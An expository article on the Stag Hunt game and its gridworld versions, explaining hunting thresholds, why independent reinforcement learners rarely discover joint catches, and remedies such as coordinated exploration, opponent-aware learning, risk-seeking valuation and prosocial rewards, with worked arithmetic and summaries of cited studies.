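# Stag Hunt games in gridworlds and the problem of simultaneous exploration

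## The Stag Hunt, from payoff table to grid

The Stag Hunt is a game in which two players do best by hunting a stag together, but each can take a smaller reward alone. A player who hunts the stag alone gets the worst result. The story comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*, and game theorists use the game to study groups that settle for a poor outcome even though every member would prefer the same better one.

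Machine-learning researchers also simulate the game on a grid of squares containing a stag, a few plants or hares, and two or more agents, which are programs that choose moves and collect rewards. The agents begin by moving more or less at random and adjust as rewards come in, and they often end up foraging. There are two plausible reasons. The agents may never have stood on the stag at the same moment, so they have no evidence that hunting together is rewarded. Or each may have walked onto the stag alone early on, been penalized, and learned to avoid it. Both cases can look identical in a plot of rewards, and a remedy for one may not help with the other.

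### The table and its two stable outcomes

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, define the two-player game by four payoffs. Each cell below shows the row player's payoff, and the partner faces the same table.

| | Partner hunts | Partner forages |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt** | h | g |
| **Forage** | c | m |

The game is a Stag Hunt when h > c ≥ m > g. Foraging may yield a little more reward while the partner hunts, so c can exceed m, but in many versions the two are equal.

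A pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium when neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. Joint hunting is an equilibrium because each player gets h and would get only c by switching to foraging (h > c). Joint foraging is also an equilibrium because each player gets m and would get only g by switching to hunting (m > g). If one player hunts and the other forages, the pair is not an equilibrium, because either player would gain by switching to match the other. Joint hunting is the payoff-dominant equilibrium, meaning the one that gives every player the most.

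The Stag Hunt is more favorable to cooperation than the better-known Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player always gains by betraying a cooperative partner, so cooperation needs some threat of retaliation. Peysakhovich and Lerer point out that retaliation can't make a better outcome possible in a Stag Hunt, because the best possible outcome is already an equilibrium. A player instead needs enough confidence that the partner will also hunt the stag.

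How much is enough follows from the table. Let p be the probability that the partner hunts. Hunting pays at least as well as foraging when

p·h + (1 − p)·g ≥ p·c + (1 − p)·m

which rearranges to p(h − c) ≥ (1 − p)(m − g). Here h − c is what a hunter gains over a forager if the partner shows up, and m − g is what the hunter loses if the partner doesn't. Solving for p gives the hunting threshold:

p* = (m − g) / ((h − c) + (m − g))

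If h = 2, c = m = 1 and g = −1, the gain is 1, the loss is 2, and p* = 2/3. At p = 2/3, the expected payoff from hunting is 2/3 × 2 − 1/3 × 1 = 1, the same as from foraging. Raising g to 0 lowers the threshold to 1/2. Lowering g to −4 raises the threshold to 5/6, although the payoff from a successful hunt doesn't change.

The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action has the higher expected payoff when the partner is equally likely to hunt or forage. Foraging is therefore risk-dominant when p* > 1/2, or equivalently m − g > h − c. A footnote in Peysakhovich and Lerer reverses this, with hunting as the risk-dominant choice when p* > 1/2. This must be a slip, because the same footnote ties risk dominance to the outcome that learning reaches from more starting points, and a high p* leaves fewer starting points that lead to hunting.

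The definition of a Stag Hunt does not require foraging to be risk-dominant. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) gives a textbook example with h = 4, c = 3, m = 1 and g = 0, for which p* is exactly 1/2 and neither outcome is risk-dominant. A large enough h pushes the threshold close to zero. Some papers, including *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma* (Yasir, Howes and colleagues, 2024), nonetheless use "risk-dominant" as a synonym for joint foraging, so p* is worth computing before accepting the label.

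### Where learning ends up

The threshold also helps predict where learning leads. Peysakhovich and Lerer imagine two players who each hold a belief about how likely the other is to hunt, choose the better reply to that belief, and update it after seeing what the other did. If both start above p*, they hunt, grow more confident in each other, and keep hunting. If both start below, they keep foraging. If one starts above and one below, the result depends on the details of the learning rule. The starting points that lead to an equilibrium are its basin of attraction. For p* = 2/3 and starting beliefs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, both players start above the threshold in one-ninth of pairs, both start below in four-ninths, and the remaining four-ninths are split.

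Persistent mistakes make hunting together even harder to sustain. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) analyzes a Stag Hunt that pays 4 for hunting together, 1 for hunting alone and 3 for foraging, so p* is again 2/3. One player at a time reconsiders, usually choosing the better reply to the partner's current choice but sometimes slipping. When slips are frequent, the pair spends 26% of its time hunting together and 43% foraging together. As slips become rare, the foraging share rises to 99.995%. This happens because a player who strays from the joint hunt loses 1, while a player who strays from joint foraging loses 2, so slips away from foraging become rare much faster. Garrido-Merchán concludes that more samples or a larger network would not close the gap.

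That result is about incentives alone, because each player in the calculation can compare the two payoffs at every revision without having to find the stag first.

### Agents that learn by trial

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions lead to reward. At each step it observes its situation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, often by giving each action a probability, and training changes the policy to increase total reward. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, divides the methods into two families. Value-based methods estimate how much reward each action leads to and use those estimates to choose actions. Policy gradient methods adjust the action probabilities directly.

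Both depend on exploration, since an agent learns nothing about an action it never takes. Leibo and colleagues use a common method in which the agent, with probability ε, ignores its estimates and picks an action uniformly at random. They start ε at 1, so every action is random at first, and lower it steadily to 0.1.

The simplest way to train several agents in the same world is to give each one its own learning algorithm and reward and let it treat the others as part of the environment. Such agents are called independent learners. Garrido-Merchán explains when this approach is sound. If the other agents' policies stay fixed, the remaining agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem, and solving it gives the best reply to those policies. But the others are learning too, so an action that was bad earlier may be good now. For example, walking up to the stag may start to work once the partner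 comes along, but the agent's earlier experience still leads it to avoid doing so.

Centralised training is the main alternative. The training algorithm may use every agent's observations and actions, though each agent later acts on its own. Amato distinguishes this from full central control, in which one controller still chooses the joint action (the combination of all agents' actions in a step) after training. Full control scales badly, since two agents with five moves each have 25 joint actions and three have 125. With either approach, the algorithm can evaluate a joint catch properly, but only once one has occurred or there is some other basis for predicting the reward.

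### From one choice to many moves

The formal setting for all this is a Markov game, which game theorists also call a stochastic game. It consists of:

- a set of states, here the positions of the agents, the stag and the plants;
- a set of actions for each agent;
- a transition rule, which gives the probabilities of the next state from the current state and the joint action;
- a reward function for each agent;
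- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which shrinks later rewards.

An agent's value from a starting state is its expected sum of rewards, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ^t. A payoff table is the special case with a single state. At γ = 0.99, the default in Leibo and colleagues, the reward for a stag ten steps away is discounted to about 90% of its full amount, so distance alone can make a nearby plant relatively more attractive.

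On the grid, an agent can only step up, down, left or right, so hunting is a property of a whole policy rather than a single action. The policy has to produce a long run of moves that brings the agent to the stag, ideally when its partner gets there. The agent has to learn whether to hunt and how to hunt at the same time. Learning how to hunt may be much harder than learning to pick up a plant, because the random moves of early exploration seldom bring two agents onto the same square at once.

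In the payoff table, both players choose without seeing the other's choice, but on the grid, as Leibo and colleagues observe, each can see some of what the other is starting to do. A hunter can therefore walk towards the stag and turn back if the partner doesn't follow. In their hunting game Wolfpack, some agents learned to find each other first and then chase the prey together, while others learned to find the prey and wait beside it until the partner arrived. Waiting beside the prey carries far less risk than the "hunt" row of the table suggests, provided that the rules allow it.

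### What designers vary

Gridworld versions of the Stag Hunt differ in how the stag moves. In Peysakhovich and Lerer's 5×5 grid, it steps towards the nearest agent, which makes it hard for agents to wait nearby. In *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (2024), it stays in its corner, and both agents can reach it in two moves from the start. The stags in *Theory of Minds* (2019) move away from nearby hunters, who have to corner them. Yasir and colleagues include versions in which the stag moves at random.

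The catch rule determines how exactly the agents must time their arrival. The strict form requires both agents to be on the stag's square in the same step. *Game Theory of Mind* (Yoshida, Dolan and Friston, 2008) used a looser rule in an early version with 16 positions in a line, where players move in turn and get the stag reward when both are at or near its position. *Think Smart, Act SMARL!* (2024) has an adjustable minimum number of hunters. It also moves the stag elsewhere after any attempt, even a failed one, so an agent that arrives a step early spoils the hunt for its partner too. Under Peysakhovich and Lerer's rules, the stag disappears only after a joint catch.

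The penalty for a lone attempt is g in the table. Many grids subtract points from an agent that steps on the stag by itself. Random exploration triggers this penalty much more easily than it produces a joint catch, so raising the penalty changes both p* and what the agents experience in their first hours of training. Removing the penalty is a useful test, because if agents still forage when a lone attempt only wastes time, the penalty can't be the explanation.

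Finally, the designer decides who receives the reward. With individual rewards, only the lone hunter is fined, and only the forager is rewarded for the plant. With a shared reward, every agent receives the same number, so a forager is also fined when its partner hunts alone. Sharing the reward doesn't remove the coordination problem. When c = m, joint foraging is still an equilibrium, because a player who switched to hunting alone would lower the shared total.

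### Recovering a table from a grid

After so many changes, a grid game may no longer be a Stag Hunt. Leibo and colleagues test this by measurement, for example in Wolfpack. In this game, two wolves chase a prey, and when one touches it, every wolf within a set radius receives a reward, which is larger if both are there. The researchers train some agents with a wide radius and a large group bonus, which produces pack hunters, and others with a narrow radius and a small bonus, which produces lone wolves. They use the pack hunters' policies as the cooperative ones and the lone wolves' as the defecting ones.

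They then draw policies from the two sets, play them against each other in all four pairings, and average the rewards from repeated play to get an empirical payoff table. Two cooperators each receive R, two defectors each receive P, and in a mixed pair the cooperator receives S and the defector receives T. R, S, T and P correspond to h, g, c and m above. The table describes a social dilemma if R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and if players are tempted to defect by greed (T > R, so exploiting a cooperator beats joining one), fear (P > S, so mutual defection beats cooperating alone), or both. A Stag Hunt has fear without greed, while a Prisoner's Dilemma has both.

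A sequential social dilemma is a Markov game with a set of cooperative policies and a set of defecting policies, where the empirical payoff table meets these conditions from at least one state. Cooperation on a grid comes in degrees, so the researchers sort policies by cut-offs on some measured behaviour, and policies between the cut-offs belong to neither set. They found Stag Hunts, Prisoner's Dilemmas and games of Chicken (greed without fear) in Wolfpack.

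To fill in R, the method needs policies that already hunt together, which Leibo and colleagues got by training under generous conditions. A grid can therefore yield a proper Stag Hunt table even if agents trained in it from scratch would never catch the stag together.

Their own results show that a payoff table doesn't capture everything that affects whether agents cooperate. Wolfpack and a second game, Gathering, in which agents compete for apples and can knock each other out with a beam, both produced Prisoner's Dilemma tables. Yet agents with larger neural networks defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. The researchers' explanation is that larger networks are better able to learn the harder behaviour, which is defection in Gathering and cooperation in Wolfpack. Aiming a beam at a rival takes more skill than picking apples, and hunting as a pack requires keeping track of a partner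 whom a lone wolf can ignore.

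## Why independent explorers rarely catch the stag together

Neither agent can learn that hunting together is rewarded until both are on the stag in the same step, and neither yet has any reason to go there. This is the problem of simultaneous exploration, in which several agents must try their parts of a joint action at once, before any of them has seen its reward. Random movement seldom achieves this, as some simple arithmetic shows.

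### Counting catches on 25 squares

If two agents are each on an independently chosen random square of a 5×5 grid, each is on the stag's square with probability 1/25, so both are there with probability 1/625. Exactly one is there with probability 2 × 1/25 × 24/25 = 48/625, so lone attempts are 48 times as common as joint ones.

Peysakhovich and Lerer pay each agent 5 points for a joint catch on a grid of this size. Let f be the fine for a lone attempt, so that g = −f in the payoff table. An agent that steps on the stag finds its partner there one time in 25, so the step is worth on average

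(1/25) × 5 − (24/25) × f

This is negative once f exceeds 5/24, or about 0.21. With a fine of 1 point, the average is −0.76.

Removing the penalty doesn't make the stag attractive either. The same grid holds two plants worth 1 point each, and a randomly placed agent earns about 0.08 points per step from them. It earns only a tenth as much from joint catches, 0.008 points per step, even though each catch is worth 5 points.

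On a grid with K squares, there are 2(K − 1) lone attempts for every joint one, which comes to 126 on an 8×8 grid. Requiring more hunters has a far larger effect:

| Agents present, all required | All on the stag | Exactly one on the stag | Lone attempts per joint catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 625 | 48 in 625 | 48 |
| 3 | 1 in 15,625 | 1,728 in 15,625 | 1,728 |
| 4 | 1 in 390,625 | 55,296 in 390,625 | 55,296 |

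Adding agents makes catches more frequent if the number needed to catch the stag stays the same. If there are three agents on the grid and any two can catch the stag, a catch happens about once every 214 steps, roughly three times as often as with two agents.

These figures assume that positions are redrawn at random at every step. They give the right long-run average for a stag that never moves, even after a catch, because an agent that picks one of four directions at random, and stays put when it hits a wall, spends equal time on every square. But the catches would come in clumps, because two agents that have just met on the stag are still close to it. Starting positions also matter in short episodes. If both agents start diagonally next to a motionless stag, each has a 1/8 chance of being on it after two steps. The chance that both are there is 1/64, so lone arrivals outnumber joint ones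 by only 14 to 1.

The stag's movement also affects the odds of a joint catch. Peysakhovich and Lerer point out that when the stag chases the nearest agent, the other agent has to wander onto it by chance. When they made the stag run away instead, their agents never learned to hunt.

The biggest omission is learning. Agents move uniformly only until rewards start to change their policies. Any agent that touches a plant gets a reward, so the agents soon begin to walk toward plants, and they may be visiting the stag on fewer than 1 in 25 steps before their first joint catch.

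### Exploring on top of a habit

Once an agent has a settled policy, exploring means departing from it. If each agent has five actions and picks one at random with probability ε = 0.1, it takes any particular action that it doesn't currently prefer with probability 0.1/5, or 1 in 50. Two agents that explore independently will both take the necessary actions in the same step 1 time in 2,500. At the start of training, when ε is 1, the chance is 1 in 25, so lowering ε to 0.1 makes the joint action a hundred times rarer. If each agent has to take two particular actions in a row that it doesn't currently prefer, the chance at ε = 0.1 is 1 in 6.25 million.

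*Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) gives the general formula as (ε/m)^N for N agents with m actions each. With the same ε and five actions, the probability is 1 in 125,000 for three agents and about 1 in 312 million for five agents.

The chance that at least one agent disrupts an established plan rises with the number of agents. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the probability that at least one of n agents explores in a given step as 1 − (1 − ε)^n. At ε = 0.1, that is 19% for two agents and 41% for five. In games that penalize mismatched actions, larger groups therefore incur more penalties from exploration and make fewer joint discoveries.

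*Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Jo, Lee and Han, 2026) concludes that when agents explore separately, most of their joint actions stay close to the one currently rated best. Its algorithm keeps a short list of the next-best joint actions, and the agents communicate during training so that they all try the same entry. The agents therefore deviate together much more often, but a joint catch must first be on the list, which requires some estimate of its value.

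### Missing evidence and learned avoidance

Agents may end up foraging because they have caught the stag together too rarely for it to affect what they learned, or because they have learned from lone attempts to expect a loss. A policy gradient for one round of the payoff table shows how these two causes differ.

Let x be the probability that an agent hunts and y the probability that its partner does. The agent's expected reward is

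V = x[y·h + (1 − y)·g] + (1 − x)[y·c + (1 − y)·m]

The slope of V with respect to x is y(h − c) − (1 − y)(m − g). In practice, a policy gradient method adjusts a parameter θ, which a formula such as x = 1/(1 + e^−θ) converts into a probability. A small change in θ changes x by x(1 − x) times as much, so

dV/dθ = x(1 − x)[y(h − c) − (1 − y)(m − g)]

In *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) derive the general form for two actions, which is x(1 − x) times the difference in expected reward.

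The bracket is zero when y equals the hunting threshold p*. With h = 2, c = m = 1 and g = −1, it takes these values:

| y | Push toward hunting, y(h − c) | Push toward foraging, (1 − y)(m − g) | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.20 | +0.70 |
| 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.80 | −1.70 |
| 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.92 | −1.88 |

As y falls to zero, the push toward hunting disappears and the push toward foraging reaches its maximum. The partner's update follows the same formula with x and y swapped, so when either agent hunts less, the other's update shifts further toward foraging. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, prove that the chance of reaching joint hunting from uniformly random starting policies goes to zero as h − c becomes small relative to m − g.

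On a grid, y is effectively the probability that the partner is on the stag when the agent gets there. It depends on the partner's skill as well as its willingness. Two agents that both head for the stag but can't time their arrival produce the same low y as two agents that prefer plants. Under random movement, y is 1/25 (the last row of the table). Even without a fine, an agent choosing between a 1-point plant and a joint catch worth 5 points needs y above 1/5 to prefer the stag, which is five times the value under random movement.

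The factor x(1 − x) causes further delay. Russell and colleagues show that the rate at which x itself changes contains this factor squared. An agent that hunts 2% of the time therefore responds about 160 times more slowly than one that hunts half the time, even if the partner has become perfectly reliable.

The analysis so far describes the average update, but agents learn from samples. If positions are random and independent from step to step, a batch of 100 steps contains nearly eight lone attempts on average, but about 85% of batches contain no joint catch. Collecting more samples is enough if the average update favors hunting, as it does when lone attempts carry no penalty and there is nothing else to collect. If the average favors foraging, more samples of the same random play will make the agents avoid the stag more reliably.

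More exploration is therefore a sensible remedy when agents lack evidence, but it is doubtful that it helps once they have learned to avoid the stag. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (2020) analyzes two-action coordination games in which agents temporarily explore more and then stop, which can move them from one basin of attraction to the other. In some of these games, however, the agents can't tell in advance which basin they will end up in, because that depends on how much the partner explores and whether both explore at the same time.

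Experiments by Bharadwaj and colleagues come close to isolating the effect of missing evidence. Their Kant-Q algorithm is for games in which all agents have the same actions and interchangeable roles. Each agent updates its estimates only on steps when all agents happen to take the same action, so it can't learn to avoid an action from a failed attempt at coordination.

They tested it on a simulated fishery in which each agent chooses one of eight catch sizes every month, and the lake collapses if the agents take too much. With five agents, each exploring independently half the time, all five try a catch size that nobody currently prefers about once in a million visits, and the whole training run lasted a million steps. After this training, the lake survived 5.4 months out of 12 on average, and each agent caught 50 tons. The researchers then gave all agents the same random seed, so they drew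 identical random actions at every step. The lake now survived all 12 months and each agent caught 120 tons, the best result possible under a common policy. Sharing a seed also worked with 200 agents, whereas independent exploration led to collapse in the first month.

The fishery is not a Stag Hunt, because each agent has an incentive to take more than its share. It is still a useful comparison, because changing only how the agents explored was enough to turn failure into success. The remedy would need adapting for a hunting grid, where two hunters on opposite sides of a stag need to make different moves. If they always moved in the same direction, they would stay the same distance apart until one hit a wall.

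Agents can also learn to avoid a reward that is easy to find. Garrido-Merchán works through a small game with a shared payoff in which the best joint action is worth 10. A central controller finds it immediately, but independent learners settle for the worst equilibrium, worth 4, because each judges its actions by how well they do with a partner that is still exploring. This is called relative overgeneralisation, which means preferring an action that does fairly well with many partner actions to one that does best with a single partner action. Central training does not always prevent it. *Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that two common centralised methods, VDN and QMIX, undervalue the best joint action when the reward drops sharply if any agent fails to do its part.

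### What a central learner had and had not tried

*Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (Atif, Atif and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the joint action space a team had covered by the end of training. Two predators chase two prey on a 5×5 or 8×8 grid with a few obstacles. Each step, every agent moves in one of four directions or stays put. A predator gains 100 points when it captures prey and loses 5 points per step, and the episode ends after two captures or 200 steps. The six settings differ in the agents' relative speed and whether they can tire. Each setting ran for 200,000 episodes with ten random seeds. Agents began by choosing all their actions at random, and the share of random actions fell to 10% after about 23,000 episodes.

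All the learners are tabular, meaning they store a separate value for every action in every arrangement of the four agents. They use no neural network, so what they learn in one arrangement doesn't transfer to similar ones. An independent predator stores values for its own five actions, while a central learner stores values for the team's 25 joint actions. The experiments used these joint values in two ways. In the first, each predator averages them over its partner's possible actions and takes the action with the highest average. In the second, called joint execution, both predators carry out the joint action with the highest value, and they also explore as a team. At 10% exploration, the team tries a particular non-preferred joint action 1 time in 250, ten times as often as two predators exploring separately.

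On the 5×5 grid, with faster prey and unlimited stamina, joint execution cut the time for two captures from 40.8 steps to 23.7. In the other 5×5 settings, it helped little or not at all. On the 8×8 grid, it was 6–15% slower than averaging in every setting.

A likely explanation is that the predators experienced too few of the large grid's possible situations. The small grid has about 280,000 possible arrangements of the four agents, and the predators visited nearly all of them many times. The large grid has 11.3 million, of which the predators reached about half, and about half of those only once. Atif and colleagues also checked the situations that the jointly controlled team encountered. In 14–27% of visits on the small grid, the team had never tried the joint action it rated best, compared with 80–94% on the large grid.

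The two causes of failure help explain this. In the one favorable setting on the small grid, the team had tried most of the joint actions it rated best, but averaging over the partner's possible moves hid their value, so acting on the joint values directly helped. On the large grid, the team had little experience to act on, so changing how it used its table could not help. Atif and colleagues consider thin coverage a plausible reason for the difference but did not test it directly.

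A team can rate an untried action best because all values start at zero and most rewards are negative, so trying an action usually lowers its value. This encourages the team to try new actions, yet most of the larger table remained empty. Other starting values could change the percentages, but the researchers did not test any.

The study also has a more basic limit as evidence about the Stag Hunt, because one predator can capture prey alone. The untried joint actions were therefore not necessarily missed joint catches. The researchers built a version that requires two predators but did not run it. A neural network might need less coverage, because it can generalize across similar positions. Because both grids had the same training budget, the study also can't show whether the larger one would have caught up with proportionally more episodes.

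One of its measurements shows that frequent joint catches don't necessarily mean the predators are cooperating. On the small grid, trained predators were together at a capture more often than random ones in 20 of 24 combinations of learning method and setting. But they were less likely to be on opposite sides of the prey in 21 of the 24, and the pair captured more together than each predator's performance with a random partner would predict in only two. Two predators that each chase the nearest prey would produce the same pattern.

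### Learning that anticipates the partner's learning

Ordinary policy gradient treats the partner's policy as fixed during each update. An agent could instead account for how its own behavior affects what the partner learns next. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (Shcherbinin, Redina et al., 2026) tests whether this enlarges the basin of attraction of joint hunting. It uses Meta-MAPG, an existing algorithm that adds two corrections to the ordinary update, one for the effect of the agent's current policy on its own later learning and one for its effect on the partner's.

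The payoff table shows why the partner correction should favor hunting. In the common case c = m, the agent's expected reward rises with the partner's hunting probability at the rate x(h − g). The partner's gradient rises with the agent's hunting probability at the rate y(1 − y)[(h − c) + (m − g)]. Both rates are positive, so an agent that looks one update ahead has an additional reason to hunt, because hunting makes the partner more likely to hunt, which benefits the agent. However, the first rate is proportional to x, so this reason is weak for an agent that rarely hunts.

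Pairs of agents started from 441 combinations of hunting probabilities, spaced evenly on a 21×21 grid. This grid covers starting policies for the one-shot game, not positions in a gridworld. Ordinary policy gradient led to joint hunting from 27.0% of the starting points, and Meta-MAPG from 42.6%. In a separate test with 100 paired runs, the correction for the agent's own learning left the success rate at 27%, while the correction for the partner's learning alone raised it to 42%. Stronger corrections raised the share of successful starting points to as much as 62.8%. Larger updates don't explain the gain, since ordinary policy gradient with updates scaled to the same size stayed at 27.2%.

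A permanent correction can move the point where learning settles away from the original equilibrium. In theory, fading the correction out after the agents have entered the basin of attraction avoids this. Fading did not reduce joint hunting in the experiment, where 42.5% of runs ended in joint hunting with fading and 41.25% without.

A larger basin helps against learned avoidance, but it doesn't by itself help agents discover the joint catch. In the one-shot game, hunting is a single action that an agent can take at any time. If both agents start with a hunting probability of 0.3, they hunt together in 9% of rounds and see the reward almost at once. The newly successful starting points lie along the old boundary between the basins, where a small push toward hunting is enough. Untrained agents on a grid are far from that boundary if their chance of meeting on the stag is 1 in 25. They also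 have to estimate the correction from their own experience, and a sample with no joint catch contains no evidence that a partner's presence is valuable.

Neural-network tests by Shcherbinin and colleagues are consistent with this caution. The hardest test used a version of the cooking game Overcooked in which a counter separates two cooks and neither can make soup alone. A standard policy gradient method could not learn the task within a million steps, so the researchers added rewards for intermediate steps such as picking up an onion. Even with these rewards, the median final score over 25 runs was zero for every method. The correction for the partner's learning had the highest mean, 4.77 against 3.10 for independent learners, but one run that scored 117 accounts for nearly all of that mean, and the researchers call the signal fragile.

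### Agents that favor risk

The agents so far judge an action by its average reward. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, study large populations whose members weigh risk differently. An agent values an uncertain reward R at (1/β) log E[e^(βR)], where E denotes the average. A positive β gives extra weight to high rewards, a negative β gives extra weight to low ones, and at β = 0 the formula reduces to the ordinary average. The hunting threshold becomes

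p*(β) = (e^(βm) − e^(βg)) / [(e^(βh) − e^(βc)) + (e^(βm) − e^(βg))]

With h = 2, c = m = 1 and g = −1, the threshold is 2/3 at β = 0. It falls to about 0.33 at β = 1 and rises to 0.91 at β = −1.

In one version of their model, as in the Stag Hunt that Garrido-Merchán analyzes, agents reconsider one at a time and occasionally make mistakes. In this version, however, the probability of a mistake doesn't depend on how much payoff it loses, so the long-run outcome depends on how many mistakes it takes to leave each equilibrium. In a population of 100 with a threshold of 2/3, 67 foragers have to hunt by mistake before hunting becomes the better reply, but only 34 hunters have to forage by mistake before foraging does. As mistakes become rare, such a population spends almost all its time foraging. At β = 1 the two numbers swap, and it spends almost all its time hunting. For these payoffs, the switch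 happens at about β = 0.48. Mohammadi and colleagues prove that, if the population is large enough, there is such a switching point in every two-action game whose highest-payoff equilibrium differs from its safest one.

This remedy for learned avoidance changes how agents weigh the loss from hunting alone against the reward for a joint catch, and it assumes that agents already know both payoffs. In the model, a forager that switches to hunting by mistake starts hunting immediately, whereas on a grid it would still have to find the stag.

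On the 25-square grid, where a joint catch earns 5 points and a lone attempt is fined 1, the same valuation puts stepping on the stag above zero for an agent with β above roughly 0.46, even though its partner is there only one time in 25. This holds only if the agent's experience includes joint catches in about that proportion. If it has only ever stepped on the stag alone, the formula gives −1 for any β, because even a very risk-seeking agent can't give extra weight to a reward it has never received.

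## The chasing stag: agents rewarded for their partner's gains

A designer can also make hunting more attractive by rewarding each agent for what its partner earns. In 2017, Peysakhovich and Lerer tried this on payoff tables and then on a grid with a stag that chases the agents. Changing only one agent's reward worked almost as well as changing both on the two-player table, but did little on the grid.

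### The rules of the grid

The researchers use the name Markov Stag Hunt for the 5×5 game with two plants worth 1 point each and a stag worth 5 points to each agent if both step onto it together. A plant reappears on another square after an agent picks it, as does the stag after a joint catch. An agent that moves onto the stag alone loses f points, a penalty the researchers varied.

The stag steps toward the nearest agent. It can never catch an agent that keeps moving away, so a trained agent can avoid the penalty for a whole episode. An agent that moves at random often runs into the stag.

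Each policy is a neural network that takes an image of the board as input. Training lasted 200,000 episodes of about 250 steps each, and the policy gradient algorithm updated the networks after every 64 episodes, or about 16,000 steps. If both agents were on random squares at every step, the first batch would contain about 26 joint catches and 1,200 lone attempts. The agents had therefore probably received the joint reward before their first update, though they had been penalized far more often.

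### Mixing in the partner's reward

A prosocial agent, in Peysakhovich and Lerer's terms, trains on a mixture of both players' rewards:

U = (1 − α) × own reward + α × partner's reward

At α = 0 the agent is selfish, at α = 0.5 it weights its own reward and its partner's equally, and at α = 1 it ignores its own. Changing α changes only the reward the agent learns from, not the points the game awards.

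In the payoff table, two players who make the same choice earn the same amount, so mixing their rewards makes no difference. If they choose differently, the hunter earns g and the forager earns c. A prosocial hunter then counts (1 − α)g + αc, and a prosocial forager counts (1 − α)c + αg. Hunting is the better choice when

p·h + (1 − p)[(1 − α)g + αc] > p[(1 − α)c + αg] + (1 − p)m

Solving for p gives the new hunting threshold:

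p*(α) = [(m − g) − α(c − g)] / [(h − c) + (m − g)]

With h = 2, c = m = 1 and g = −1, the threshold is (2 − 2α)/3. A selfish player (α = 0) needs a partner who hunts at least 2/3 of the time, and raising α to 0.5 lowers the threshold to 1/3.

Peysakhovich and Lerer's theorem follows from the formula. Since c is greater than g, the threshold falls as α rises, so the basin of attraction of joint hunting grows when either player becomes more prosocial. Once α exceeds (m − g)/(c − g), hunting is better whatever the partner does, and joint hunting is the only stable outcome. When c = m, this bound is 1, so an agent would have to disregard its own reward completely to reach it.

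Equal weighting also makes hunting risk-dominant in every Stag Hunt, however badly a lone hunter does. At α = 0.5, hunting alone and foraging alone are both worth (c + g)/2 to the agent. Against a partner who is equally likely to hunt or forage, these terms cancel, and the choice depends only on h and m, of which h is always larger.

The theorem needs only one prosocial player, although two are better. If each player's starting belief is a random number between 0 and 1, the example payoffs divide the starting points as follows:

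| Players with α = 0.5 | Both start above their threshold | Both start below | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/9 | 4/9 | 4/9 |
| One | 2/9 | 2/9 | 5/9 |
| Both | 4/9 | 1/9 | 4/9 |

Peysakhovich and Lerer trained policy gradient agents on this table with various values of g. One prosocial agent led to joint hunting almost as often as two did, though neither setup guaranteed it.

### More players and other games

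With five players, the benefit depended on which agents played each other. In one set of experiments, each agent chose a single action and played it against all its neighbors in a network. In a star-shaped network, making the central agent prosocial greatly increased the chance that everyone would hunt, because the four outer agents played only against the center. When every agent played against every other, one prosocial agent had little influence.

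Prosocial rewards did worst in the weak-link game. Five players each choose an effort from 0 to 5, and each receives A times the lowest effort in the group, minus their own effort. The group coordinated poorly even when A was high and all five players were prosocial. Suppose one player chooses 2 while the others choose at random. Raising the effort to 3 helps only if all four others have chosen 3 or more, which happens 1 time in 16. Counting the others' gains increases the reward when this happens, but doesn't make it happen more often.

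The researchers also built other games that unfold over many steps. In Harvest, plants on a 5×5 grid start young and later mature. An agent that picks a young plant gets 1 point, while picking a mature one gives both agents 2 points. Waiting is the risky choice, because the partner may pick the plant while it is still young.

In Escalation, the two agents gain 1 point each by stepping together onto a lit square, and then a neighboring square lights up. If one agent leaves the path, the game ends and the other loses points in proportion to the length of the pair's streak. A version based on the video game Pong works similarly, with each hit of the ball extending the streak. Prosocial rewards helped in these games too, and the improvement was more gradual than in the Markov Stag Hunt. A pair can learn to cooperate for three steps, then four, then five, whereas the Markov Stag Hunt has no intermediate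 stage between avoiding the stag and catching it together.

### Why one prosocial agent was not enough

One prosocial agent helped in Harvest but made little difference in the Markov Stag Hunt. Peysakhovich and Lerer attribute the difference to what agents find through random exploration. In Harvest, an agent that wanders onto a mature plant receives 2 points, and so does its partner, wherever the partner is, so each agent can discover the value of mature plants by itself. If one then learns to wait, more plants mature and the other can easily learn to wait as well.

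On the stag grid, the agent being chased usually meets the stag while its partner is elsewhere, and so pays the fine. According to the researchers, even a prosocial agent learns to avoid the stag in these conditions. If both agents are prosocial, each also has a reason to join its partner on the stag. Joining raises an agent's mixed reward from −f/2 to 5, a gain of 5 + f/2, whereas a selfish agent would gain only 5. The fine that discourages an agent from meeting the stag first therefore gives its prosocial partner more reason to join it.

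In their two-page 2018 summary, Peysakhovich and Lerer state that a single prosocial agent can help both agents coordinate in these more complex games. Their detailed results support this much better for Harvest than for the Markov Stag Hunt.

### When the stag runs away

Peysakhovich and Lerer say their agents failed to hunt a fleeing stag because the two were unlikely to step on it at the same time while exploring.

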